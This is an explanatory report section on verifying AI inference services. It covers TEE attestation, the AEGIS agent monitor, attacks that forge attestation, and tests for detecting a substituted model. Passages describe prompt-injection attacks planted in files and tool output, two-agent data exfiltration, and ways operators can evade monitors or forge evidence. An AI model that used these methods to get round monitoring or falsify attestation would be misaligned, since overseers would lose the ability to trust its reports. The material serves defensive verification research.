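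Outside services can also fail. Intel warns that its service issues no token for combined processor and GPU evidence if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and that a nonce may expire during a long delay. Intel's local GPU verifier reduces the dependence on NVIDIA's service. Developers who see frequent failures may be tempted to turn the check off. Prem's software has a setting that does this, but Prem tells developers not to use it for a service that they claim is attested. The software also reports some ordinary problems, such as an invalid account key, as attestation errors, so developers have to distinguish these from actual attestation failures.

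### After the connection opens

Even a report signed a second ago mostly describes how the machine started. Suppose an attacker sends the summariser a PDF that exploits a bug in the program that reads it. The attacker can then run code inside the TEE, but the measurements stay the same because nothing has measured the program again. The program might also load new data, such as an adapter, without extending any register.

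Repeated attestation catches some later changes. Cohere repeats the check whenever the encryption key changes and says the result reflects the environment's "current state". That claim is too strong, because a new report can reveal a restart with different software, an extended register or a newly revoked certificate, but not the attacker who came in through the PDF reader. Prem's software reuses a successful check for up to 30 seconds, but even checking every second wouldn't reveal this attacker, because the measurements would stay the same.

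Restarts are easier to handle if the private key exists only in protected memory. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart a machine. The restarted machine loses its OHTTP key and creates a new one, which an old report doesn't match. It must pass attestation again to get the keys shared by the other machines. If the operator has restarted it with altered software, the other machines should refuse to give it those keys.

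A program that saves encrypted data between restarts needs more protection because, as Xie and colleagues note, the host can roll it back by supplying an older, valid copy of the data. The summariser avoids most of this danger because it saves no documents. However, it shouldn't depend on a saved list of approved versions, because the host could restore an older list that still includes a withdrawn version.

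A signed receipt for each response can show which machine produced it. A useful receipt for the summariser would cover the machine's measurements, the customer's nonce, and hashes of the document and the summary. Without the hashes, the operator could attach a genuine receipt to a summary from another model.

Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to each response. According to Cohere, the certificate identifies the environment, the policy and the time of the check. Cohere doesn't mention the request or the response, so a customer who wants to prove where a particular summary came from would need to find out whether the certificate covers those too. On AMD hardware, the customer's own proxy signs the result, which makes it a useful internal record but weak evidence in a dispute with someone who doesn't trust the customer.

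A receipt also can't expose the attacker inside the PDF reader if the compromised program can use the signing key. The attacker could then alter a summary and get a valid signature for it.

### Monitoring with AEGIS

Run-time monitoring looks at what a program does after it starts. The monitor that Li and colleagues built for AI agents on computing clusters is called AEGIS, but it is unrelated to the AEGIS router. It works as follows:

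1. Before an agent starts, someone writes a profile of what its job allows, including files, network addresses, tools, running time and the sharing of data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job.
2. A small program in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts other programs.
3. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a record of these actions and sends it to a central verifier.
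4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for agents that work together, for instance when one agent writes a file and another soon reads it.
5. If an action breaks the profile, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or stop it.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks. Three hid instructions in a shared data file, a shared temporary folder or a tool's output, and the fourth used two agents to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. This was half the reporting interval because the attacks began midway through it. By then the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time.

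Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use to 0.44%. The kernel program had a larger effect in stress tests, adding 24% to the running time when the test only opened files and 28% when it only read them.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. In simulated versions of the four attacks, two common defences and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a monitor that examined each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught three in its default configuration and all four when its list of known attack patterns was turned on. These results are promising, but the test was small, the system's own designers wrote the attacks, and a real attacker would try to stay within the profile.

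The summariser's profile could be very short. After start-up, the program may not start other programs, open outbound connections or write files. The monitor would have to be part of the measured image, because AEGIS assumes that the kernel and the collector are trustworthy, and the operator could otherwise replace them. The monitor's reports would also have to leave the machine without breaking the network claim, so the audit firm could connect to the machine and collect them.

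Monitoring still detects a violation only after it has begun, and 519 bytes could hold the most sensitive clause of a contract. A measured firewall that blocks outbound connections protects better against that leak. The monitor would be more useful for actions that the firewall doesn't cover, such as an exploited PDF reader starting a command shell. An attacker who took over the kernel could switch off both the firewall and the monitor.

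### One accepted report and three rejected ones

Suppose the customer's software receives these four reports on different days. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Check | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Signature and certificates | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Firmware version (at least 24) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
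| Debug mode | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Launch measurement (expected `9c41`) | `9c41` | `9c41` | `9c41` | `9c41` |
| Container policy (expected `e07b`) | `e07b` | `e07b` | `3d52` | `e07b` |
| GPU evidence | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Connection key | Matches | Matches | Matches | Differs |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Report 1 passes every check, so the software sends the contract. The expected values come from the audit firm's statement on version 3. The launch measurement also covers the root hash of the weights.

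Report 2 comes from a machine running exactly the approved software, but with debug mode on. Even if an engineer left it on by mistake, debug mode lets the host read the contract in memory.

Report 3 contains the hash of a different container policy, and the customer's software can't determine from the hash what changed. The operator might have installed version 4 before customers received the new reference values, or it might have allowed itself to run commands inside the container. The audit firm can find out by asking for the new policy, but the customer shouldn't send anything in the meantime.

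Report 4 is genuine and describes an approved machine, but the customer isn't connected to that machine. The operator may be relaying the report from machine A while the customer is connected to machine B. A security device in the customer's own office could cause the same mismatch if it decrypts employees' web traffic to scan for viruses. In both cases, something other than the attested machine could read the contract, so the software refuses to send it.

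## How far to trust the hardware when the operator owns it

A report that passes every check is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. The customer has to assume that this key has never left a genuine chip and that the manufacturer certifies only keys in genuine chips, because the customer's software can't test either assumption. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential AI safety audits, is too optimistic in arguing that the operator would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees, because several research groups had already broken such guarantees without a manufacturer's help.

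### What one leaked key allows

If the summariser's operator obtained the signing key from one genuine machine, it could write and sign its own report on an ordinary computer, with the approved measurements, the customer's new nonce and the key of the current connection. The signature would be valid, so the customer's software would accept the report and send the contract. The operator could then run any model, keep the contract and send it anywhere.

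Test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that each Intel SGX machine has its own key, so a leak compromises only that machine's identity. But a verifier can't distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from a legitimate one. If it accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, one stolen key can sign acceptable reports for a whole fleet of unprotected machines.

The operator could extract the key from a spare server bought for the purpose, so an inspector who checked the machines that serve customers for physical tampering would find none.

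### The physical attacks of 2025

Researchers disclosed three attacks in autumn 2025 that need cheap equipment and physical access to a server.

| Attack | Platforms affected | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical | Broke SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Physical | Gave access to protected memory |
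| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Produced accepted SGX and TDX reports for unprotected work |

KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that limited access to the server's motherboard is enough to carry out the attack. TEE.fail matters most for AI services. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the two earlier attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the machines that run the latest confidential virtual machines.

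Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *Poster: TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, then extracted Intel attestation keys from a machine whose status was "UpToDate". A customer who insisted on current firmware would still have accepted that machine.

The researchers also tried the keys on dstack. A language model front end running without any TEE protection passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer. Composite attestation can't prevent this once the processor's report is false. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could read users' data and return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

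The result for AMD was less severe. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't claim to have extracted the key that signs AMD's reports. Such an attack would still be serious for the summariser, which runs on AMD. If the operator could extract the private key for the customer's connection the same way, it could read contracts while the attested machine kept producing genuine reports.

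### Attacks that need no physical access

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time, and that it gives a malicious host full access to a virtual machine's protected memory and can forge attestation reports. AMD rates the flaw as a threat to the virtual machine's integrity but not its confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with the reported memory access.

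AMD had fixes ready between late November and mid-December 2025, about four months before the disclosure. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware versions that verifiers should require. In decimal, these are 29 for EPYC 7003 processors (which must also report a particular mitigation bit), 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A verifier that applied one minimum to all four series would reject patched machines or accept vulnerable ones.

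Requiring a minimum version works because the chip derives its signing key from the firmware version. Old firmware shouldn't be able to compute the key of a newer version, so an operator can't pass it off as updated. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) defeated this protection on the EPYC 7003 series, the first generation with SEV-SNP, by using software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives all its signing keys. With that secret, an operator can forge a report for any firmware version, including future ones.

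AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD's defence against that flaw relied on verifiers recognising and rejecting old firmware, which they can no longer do reliably on these chips. The remedies Shen and Qin propose are mostly changes to the chip's design. A customer who suspects the operator should probably reject this generation of chips.

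Other flaws threaten the virtual machine without exposing a signing key. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt data on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) disclosed a software-level leak in Intel TDX, whose virtual machines still share physical hardware with the host.

### Who can rely on the chipmakers' reply

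Intel and AMD both reply that physical attacks are outside their threat models. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel points to a 2021 publication in which it said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore didn't plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to that position. AMD calls another physical attack out of scope in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, but provides mitigations anyway.

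Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access. Intel is right about what its technical documents promised, but many customers have bought the technology for the purpose Schneier describes. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in the services they attacked. Server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

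For the hospital with the rented server, the chipmakers' reply is mostly reasonable, because the cloud provider guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own machines. The reply doesn't cover Fabricked or the attack by Shen and Qin, because both use only software, so the hospital still needs to check firmware versions and avoid the oldest chips. It also has to accept some risk from the provider's technicians.

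A regulator learns very little from an attestation when the operator being checked holds the machines. The regulator is relying on the hardware to withstand the operator, whom Intel and AMD expect to guard it. The operator can work on its own machines unobserved for months, and $1,000 worth of tampering equipment would cost far less than the server it was installed in.

To forge an attestation, the operator still needs skilled staff who will keep quiet, and discovery could end its business. That may be enough of a deterrent for a low-stakes claim, such as the summariser's length limit, but not where the operator stands to gain a great deal by cheating.

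### Revocation and proof of location

Firmware updates, which require some downtime, repair software flaws like Fabricked but can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

Revocation works once someone knows which key has leaked. *TEE Anchor* warns that revocation can be slow, because someone has to report the compromise to the manufacturer and wait for it to act. If an operator extracted a key and used it only for its own false reports, nobody else would have a reason to revoke it.

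A verifier can instead accept only machines that stand in a known place. The manufacturer's certificates link each signing key to a unique number for the chip. If the operator extracts a key from a spare server, its false reports are tied to the spare server's number, and a verifier with a list of approved chips will reject them. Several schemes build on this idea or try to prove the location in other ways:

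| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or another party that signs for it | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Adds about 5 ms to each check on Intel machines |
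| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | 300 to 550 ms for each TPM report, and exposure to flaws in TPMs |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Costly evidence such as a witnessed visit, and a majority vote for each addition |

The fourth scheme comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025). TEE Anchor was also tested on data from AMD and Arm systems, though the Arm data came from an emulator.

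The list is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that owners, cloud providers or fleet managers sign the endorsements, rather than Intel. The summariser's operator could therefore sign the endorsement for its own machine.

Endorsements can also go out of date. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in revocation channel. If a cloud provider sold a server after one year, its endorsement could remain valid for another four years under the new owner. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods for this reason.

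### Custody and sealed enclosures

Third-party custody removes the operator's physical access to the machines. The summariser's machines could stand in a data centre run by a company that the operator doesn't control. The audit firm would publish a list of the chips' identification numbers, and customers' software would reject reports from any other chip. Moving the machines without publishing the list would achieve little, because the operator could still forge reports with a key from a server elsewhere.

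The operator would pay for the space, and repairs would take longer because its staff could enter only under supervision. Customers would have to trust the custodian, which needs to be independent of the operator's money and management. Someone might also have extracted a key before the machine arrived. TEE Anchor suggests resetting any platform information that could be used for forgery when the machine is installed, and Intel's SGX has a factory reset for this. Having the custodian buy the machines itself would be safer still.

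If the operator has to keep the machines, a tamper-evident enclosure could show whether anyone has opened them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed ways to verify AI clusters. For the summariser, the enclosure would have to contain the processor and its memory as well as the GPU, because the 2025 attacks targeted the processor's memory. An inspector would have to come whenever a part failed, and customers' software would again need to accept only the enclosed chips.

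### Chips from different makers and better memory encryption

An operator could also run each request on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and release a summary only if both reports pass and the outputs match. A mistake or dishonesty by one manufacturer then wouldn't be enough to falsify the result. But the operator would pay for twice the hardware, and small numerical differences between the machines could make the outputs differ even without tampering.

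Using two machines from different makers protects the answer but not the contract, because both machines read the contract and either could leak it. It is also weak against physical attacks, since TEE.fail affects both makers. Pairing an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU doesn't provide two independent checks, because the GPU's evidence depends on the processor's.

The lasting fix would be stronger memory encryption. Current server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, a weakness that both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but it protected far less memory. Chuang and colleagues give the limit as 512 MB for the older version and 1 TB for the redesigned one. TEE Anchor's designers say Intel dropped the older version partly because of its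 performance.

Two newer protections are not enough against an operator with physical access to the hardware. Intel recommends an integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops TEE.fail, which affects the same generations. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops a malicious hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but Chuang and colleagues bypassed it with physical access.

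A full repair therefore means buying new chips once someone has designed them. TEE Anchor's designers consider it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for such a repair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly notes that owners may have to replace a chip if researchers break a cryptographic algorithm built into its hardware.

### When rival countries must both accept the evidence

The manufacturer could still cheat even if the machine were perfectly guarded. According to TEE Anchor's designers, the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. It could therefore sign a report for software that never ran, or certify a key that belongs to no chip. A commercial customer can reasonably expect that Intel or AMD would not risk its business by cheating for one summarising service.

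*Double Blind Evals* relies on the operator and the chip manufacturer being unlikely to collude, but rival governments can't expect this of each other's companies, which might both answer to the same government. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit what certain AI services may do, and an American operator offers evidence from Intel and NVIDIA chips. China would have to assume that the US government could order the chipmakers to help fake the evidence, or could steal their keys. The United States would have the same objection to evidence from Chinese chips.

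Requiring attestation reports from both an American and a Chinese chip would help only if each chip could check the whole service. Each chip would then also have access to the weights and documents, and each country would worry that the other's chip was leaking its secrets.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses of AI. In one of their schemes, the countries would install verification-only hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run checks on secret data without revealing it. The verification hardware could be much simpler than a general-purpose processor, so inspectors from both countries would have a better chance of understanding it. They could choose devices at random and take them apart, which would be little use with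 a modern GPU whose design is mostly secret.

Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort, including major investment in equipment that has to be built and installed before either side can rely on it. Until then, a government that distrusts the manufacturer's home state needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's chips, such as records of the traffic entering and leaving the data centre.

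## Detecting models and copies outside the attested machines

Even if the hardware is sound and the summariser's evidence passes every check, that evidence describes only the machine that signed it. The operator may own fifty other servers, and one of them could run a different model for the operator's own use or for customers whose software never checks the evidence. Attestation cannot detect a machine that produces no evidence, a limitation called the completeness gap.

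The gap also extends to the systems around an attested machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a request may pass through several servers, such as those handling logins and scheduling, and that each can affect the user's privacy. With attested TLS, the summariser's login server can't read a contract, but it can record who sent it, when, and roughly how long it was.

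| Question | Customer, from their own connection | Regulator with wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine that decrypts this document run the approved version? | Can settle it | Can settle it for any machine it connects to |
| Do the surrounding servers record who sends documents and when? | Can't tell | Can inspect those servers and their logs |
| Do other customers get the same version? | Can't tell, unless they check too | Can compare evidence from every declared machine |
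| Does the operator run another model somewhere else? | Can't tell | Needs a list of all the operator's machines, and a way to test that the list is complete |

How much the gap matters depends on the claim. A customer who wants one contract kept private can mostly ignore the operator's other machines, as long as the contract never reaches them. If every customer's software insists on valid evidence, the operator can't serve any of them from an unapproved machine. But neither fact helps much when a regulator is enforcing a rule such as "this company runs no model with tools", because the company could break the rule internally, with no customer involved.

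### Comparing a model's outputs

An outsider can look for a substituted model by studying its outputs, without evidence from the operator's hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, assuming that the tester has genuine outputs from the promised model for comparison. The summariser's weights are private, so only its audit firm could produce these genuine outputs.

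One method is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, which are cheaper to run, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than chance.

Asking the model to identify itself works even less well. The models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantisation got a reliable answer. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" also often made other models misreport their identity.

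A third method compares two sets of outputs statistically, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within set P) + (average similarity within set Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

Here similarity is the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the genuine model agree at 20 positions, two answers from the service also agree at 20, and an answer from the model and one from the service agree at 18. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 18) = 4, which suggests that the sources differ. To check whether a result of 4 could occur by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

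Cai and colleagues set this test to flag an honest provider 5% of the time. On smaller models it caught an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, so it hardly distinguished dishonest providers from honest ones. It did better on larger models, but it detected the copy less often when only a fifth of the answers came from it.

A provider can also cheat selectively by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, so a tester should use documents that look like ordinary traffic. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an earlier tool, *LLMmap*, that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight fixed questions. This works well against a careless provider, but a dishonest one could learn to recognise the questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*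 (2026) presents a test, covering 16 models from 10 families, that estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute.

Even a perfect comparison would cover only the claim about which model answers, not the claim about what the service keeps.

### System fingerprints from the provider

A provider could make substitution easier to notice by labelling each answer with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI has a field for this, `system_fingerprint`, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

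Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field identifies a stable system. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints for six OpenAI model names, using the same account, prompt and settings throughout. Four of the names were dated versions, which many researchers treat as fixed, but each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. The undated name `gpt-4.1` returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

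Some fingerprints also appeared under more than one name. Only two of the 15 possible pairs of names shared any fingerprints, and each of these consisted of an undated name and a dated version of the same model. For example, `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shared 121 fingerprints. According to OpenAI's documentation, `gpt-4o` points to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, so an honest service would produce this overlap.

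The instability is the more serious finding because a customer who sees a fingerprint change can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the weights or just moved the request to a different server. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface. In any case, an operator under suspicion could put any value in such a field.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes audits, and outside testing for detecting unannounced changes. They would split the test questions into a public set, which anyone can repeat, and a private set that changes over time. If a provider tuned its service to pass the public questions, the private ones should still reveal the difference.

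### Checking hidden states with SVIP

A provider can also return information from the model's internal computation. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol that uses hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

1. A third-party platform trains two small networks on the promised model's hidden states.
2. For each request, the provider runs the first network on the hidden states and returns the output, about 4 KB of numbers, along with the answer.
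3. The user runs the second network on those numbers. It tries to work out something the user already knows about the prompt, such as which words it contains, and should succeed only if the numbers came from the promised model.

A provider could calculate numbers that pass this simple version without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, so SVIP adds a secret that the platform assigns.

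Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.49% of requests on average. When a provider substituted one of six smaller models, SVIP missed it in under 3% of requests. The researchers call flagging an honest provider a "false negative", which many auditors would call a false positive. Each check takes less than 0.01 seconds. Two of the five researchers work for Hyperbolic Labs, which the paper cites as an example of a platform connecting users with providers.

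Combining requests makes the verdict much more reliable. If both error rates are below 5%, 30 independent requests bring the chance of either mistake below 1 in 100,000. That calculation assumes a dishonest provider substitutes on every request. A provider that did so for one request in ten would pass about 87% of checks, compared with 96.5% for an honest one. Thirty requests are too few to distinguish those rates reliably.

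The basic protocol also takes its hidden states only from the prompt, which seems to let a provider read the prompt with the promised model and write the answer with a cheaper one. The savings would be small for a summariser, which reads far more than it writes. SVIP also needs access to the weights to train its networks, so the audit firm would have to act as the platform for the summariser.

### Re-running requests and AFTUNE

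The most direct check is to run a request again. The operator records the document, instructions, settings and summary, and the audit firm later feeds the same inputs to the approved model on its own computers. If the service is deterministic, as Shiina and colleagues made theirs, the two summaries should match exactly. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists randomness from hardware among the obstacles, because small rounding differences between chips can change a token and then everything after it.

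Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, which re-runs only part of the model and compares numbers instead of text. For a single request it works like this:

1. The provider runs the model on ordinary graphics processors. It divides the model's layers into blocks and saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next.
2. It sends the client hashes of those numbers, which commit it to them.
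3. Only then does the client choose a block to check, so the provider can't know in advance which parts to compute honestly.
4. A TEE on an ordinary processor loads that block's weights and input, repeats the calculation, and compares the result with the saved output.

The graphics processors don't need a confidential mode and the client never sees the weights, but the check still depends on one trusted chip. An operator who owns that chip could try the physical attacks described above.

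| Model | Time per request, normally | With AFTUNE's recording | Data saved per request | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 341 ms | 355–389 ms | 0.84–3.75 MB | 6.3–12.5 s |
| Qwen3 14B | 339 ms | 363–391 ms | 0.88–3.16 MB | 17.5–27 s |

The recording therefore slows requests by 4% to 15%. Larger blocks make the recording cheaper and each check slower.

These figures may leave out a larger overhead. Repeating a calculation on a different chip gives slightly different numbers, so AFTUNE has to tolerate small errors. At bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the errors were so large that an attacker could hide deliberate changes among them. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking inference. But their default is bfloat16, and they mention no other format for the timings above. Moving from 16 to 32 bits would double the memory needed for the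 weights.

If the operator has replaced the whole model, checking any block should reveal the replacement. If the operator has altered only some blocks, the chance of detection depends on how many blocks the client samples. With 100 of 1,000 blocks altered, ten random checks find at least one altered block about 65% of the time.

Both replay and AFTUNE conflict with the summariser's claim that it "keeps nothing derived from the document", because the operator has to save either the contract or megabytes of numbers calculated from it. The operator could instead keep only hashes, and customers who agree to an audit could supply their own copies. The audit firm could also send invented contracts through ordinary customer accounts and replay those.

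### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a summary came from weights with a particular hash without revealing the weights or using trusted hardware. The chance of a false proof passing is negligible. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof.

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes over 803 seconds for one request. Jin and colleagues put its overhead at up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. If each token needed its own proof at that speed, an 800-token summary would take more than a week.

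Faster proofs would not close the completeness gap either, because the operator could still run another model for which it offers no proofs.

### How many checks are enough

Re-running every request would take too much computation, so the audit firm has to sample. Suppose 1% of the summariser's recorded requests went to an unapproved model, and the firm re-runs 300 requests chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of having gone to an approved model, so the chance that all 300 did is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The firm therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

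| Share of recorded requests that break the rule | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many requests the service handles. The same 300 are enough for ten thousand or ten million, which makes sampling attractive for large operators.

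The check has to be nearly free of false alarms. If the firm used SVIP for its 300 checks, an honest operator would fail about ten of them, and a 1% violation rate would add only about three more. An exact replay or a hash comparison avoids this problem.

The calculation also works only if the records are complete. If an operator sends all its forbidden requests to an unrecorded machine, no number of checks on the records will find a violation. If it hides only half of the violations this way, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%.

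Customers can help detect missing records. If the operator commits to a hash for every request, a customer's software can confirm that its own request is on the list. Internal use has no customer to notice an omission. An inspector could compare the recorded work with the chips' electricity use, but Ruiloba Portilla notes that such measurements have wide error margins and suit only large violations. They would probably miss an operator hiding 1% of the work.

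### Covering a whole data centre

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a draft design for agreements between rival states. The draft tries to make the records complete by taking the recording away from the operator's servers:

1. Network taps, simple devices wired into the data centre's links, hash the traffic. The verifier receives only signed hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic itself or a way to reproduce it.
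2. The operator states which hashes belong to which request.
3. The verifier picks a random sample, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic.
4. The traffic goes into an air-gapped environment, meaning computers with no outside connection. There, different machines repeat the calculation and check one another's results.
5. The environment releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the request used an approved model.

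Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made, but both have to trust the guards and inspectors who make sure that no cable bypasses the taps. The design is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

The draft argues for random sampling because a state that wants to cheat secretly must avoid being caught even once. This is a reasonable argument, but the draft acknowledges that a stray cosmic ray can cause the same mismatch as a violation, so a cheating state could blame a malfunction. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

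Gloria Z sees more promise in TEEs. The post comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's position. A regulator would require every request to pass through measured software, instead of collecting users' chats. The software would apply access rules and safety filters and keep an audit log. An auditor would check the attestation evidence much as a customer's software does.

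Companies already build remote attestation systems to sell privacy, so regulators would not have to pay to develop them from scratch. The remaining difficulty is accounting for every server. A server with its confidential mode switched off can still run a model, so the regulator needs some other way to know about it. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware itself is hard to audit.

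In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. This second processor would sit in the path of the chip's data and could check or block what the chip does. A tamper-detecting enclosure would erase the chip's secrets and disable the chip if someone tried to break in. An operator could then no longer avoid the checks by leaving a feature switched off.

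They propose a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a prototype that works in a realistic environment, which the industry would still have to turn into a product. Chips already in use would remain outside the system. The plan in the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues combines several kinds of equipment and has the longer estimate of about five years mentioned above.

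Taps and new chips cover only the data centres that have them. To find undeclared machines, a regulator needs older methods of inspection, of which Ruiloba Portilla lists a number:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to destruction | Hard to apply to chips that are already in use |
| Satellite and aerial images | Can miss disguised sites, and don't show what a site is used for |
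| Inspecting suspect sites | Struggles with well-hidden or scattered machines |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Staff can lie or agree on a story |
| Financial audits | Companies can forge documents |

None of these is reliable alone, but an operator would have to defeat several at once. A large hidden data centre needs chips, electricity, money and staff, but one extra server in a rented cabinet needs very little of any of them and could be enough to summarise contracts with the wrong model.

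### How ready these methods are

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Attested inference in a TEE is rated "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration. Zero-knowledge proofs and signed certificates for each output are rated "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed on five.

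The ratings are based on documentation from four vendors, saved on 22 May 2026. At that time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented confidential inference. OpenAI has since begun its small trial of Private Inference, which fits the "near-term" rating. The trial doesn't yet justify the top rating, "currently deployable", which requires production use at a major provider.

The choice of vendors also affects the result. Ansari looked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, all of which sell access to models. Apple and WhatsApp already run attested AI services for the public, so the rating is better evidence of what those four vendors offer than of whether the technology works at scale.

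Readiness also doesn't measure how well a method resists cheating. Ansari considers twelve combinations of adversary and capability, and finds attested inference adequate in two, partly adequate in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

Of the twenty, monitoring how a provider distributes requests among its data centres comes closest to a check on completeness, and Ansari rates it as currently deployable. The provider writes the record, which shows the region each request is routed to but not the machine that processes it.
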